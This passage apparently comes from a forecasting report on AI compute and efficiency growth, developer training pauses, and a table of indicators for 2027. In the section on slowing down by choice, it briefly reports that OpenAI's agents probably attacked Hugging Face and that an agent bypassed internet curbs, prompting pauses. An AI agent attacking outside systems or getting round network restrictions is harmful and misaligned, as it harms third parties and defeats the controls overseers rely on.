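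Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would be enough to upset the forecast for the next few years. When compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 4.8-fold a year to make up the difference, which is 43 per cent faster on a logarithmic scale. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI agents have achieved this, but the speedup is modest compared with the changes laboratories report in their daily work. A forecast based on hardware alone should therefore leave more room for error on the fast side than the history of other technologies would suggest.

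### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also choose to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models, after finding that its agents had probably attacked the software company Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

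A two-week pause is a small loss, about 8 per cent of the horizon at a four-month doubling time. A longer pause would matter more, but it would differ from a shortage of chips or power because factories and builders would keep working, and the next run could use all the hardware that had arrived in the meantime. Training compute could then return to its old trend, although the laboratory would have lost some of the experiments that lead to better methods.

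Longer and more coordinated pauses are under discussion. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports on a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed it, as did chief scientists and co-founders at several laboratories. A forecaster can't derive the probability of such a pause from estimates of chips, power or data, and so has to add it to the forecast separately.

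### Observations that would separate the paths by 2028

By the end of 2027, several published figures should show whether growth is continuing, slowing or levelling off. In the table, fourfold growth in the leading laboratories' compute counts as continuation and 2.5-fold growth as a slowdown.

| Observation | Continuing growth | Slower growth | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI during 2027 | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | Less than 1.3-fold |
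| Capital spending of the major cloud companies in 2027 | About $1.2 trillion | About $900 billion | Below $730 billion |
| Rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027 | 15 points | 10 points | Less than 3 points |
| 50% time horizon at the end of 2027 | About 500 hours | About 160 hours | Less than 40 hours |

The spending figures start from the forecast of $730 billion for 2026 and assume 70 per cent growth in the first column and 23 per cent, the growth rate of cash flow, in the second. Spending should give the earliest warning, because companies announce their plans before the chips arrive. It is the weakest guide to capability, since flat spending would still add to the stock of chips.

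The time horizon is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to measure. METR would need enough tasks that take people weeks or months. If its results were still uncertain by a factor of two either way, a true horizon of 500 hours could be measured as 250, and one of 160 hours as 320. The rise in the index is easier to interpret over a single year. A gain of less than 3 points would mean that compute and methods had both nearly stopped improving, because threefold progress in methods alone should add about 7 points.

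If developers disclosed their training compute, that would settle part of the question. A single run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP before the end of 2027 would show that training compute had kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 4.

These observations are most informative together. If the laboratories' compute grows fourfold but the index gains less than 10 points, a given increase in compute is adding less capability than it used to, and forecasts based on chips and power will be too high. If the index gains 15 points while compute grows only 2.5-fold, methods are improving nearly fivefold a year, and those forecasts will be too low.
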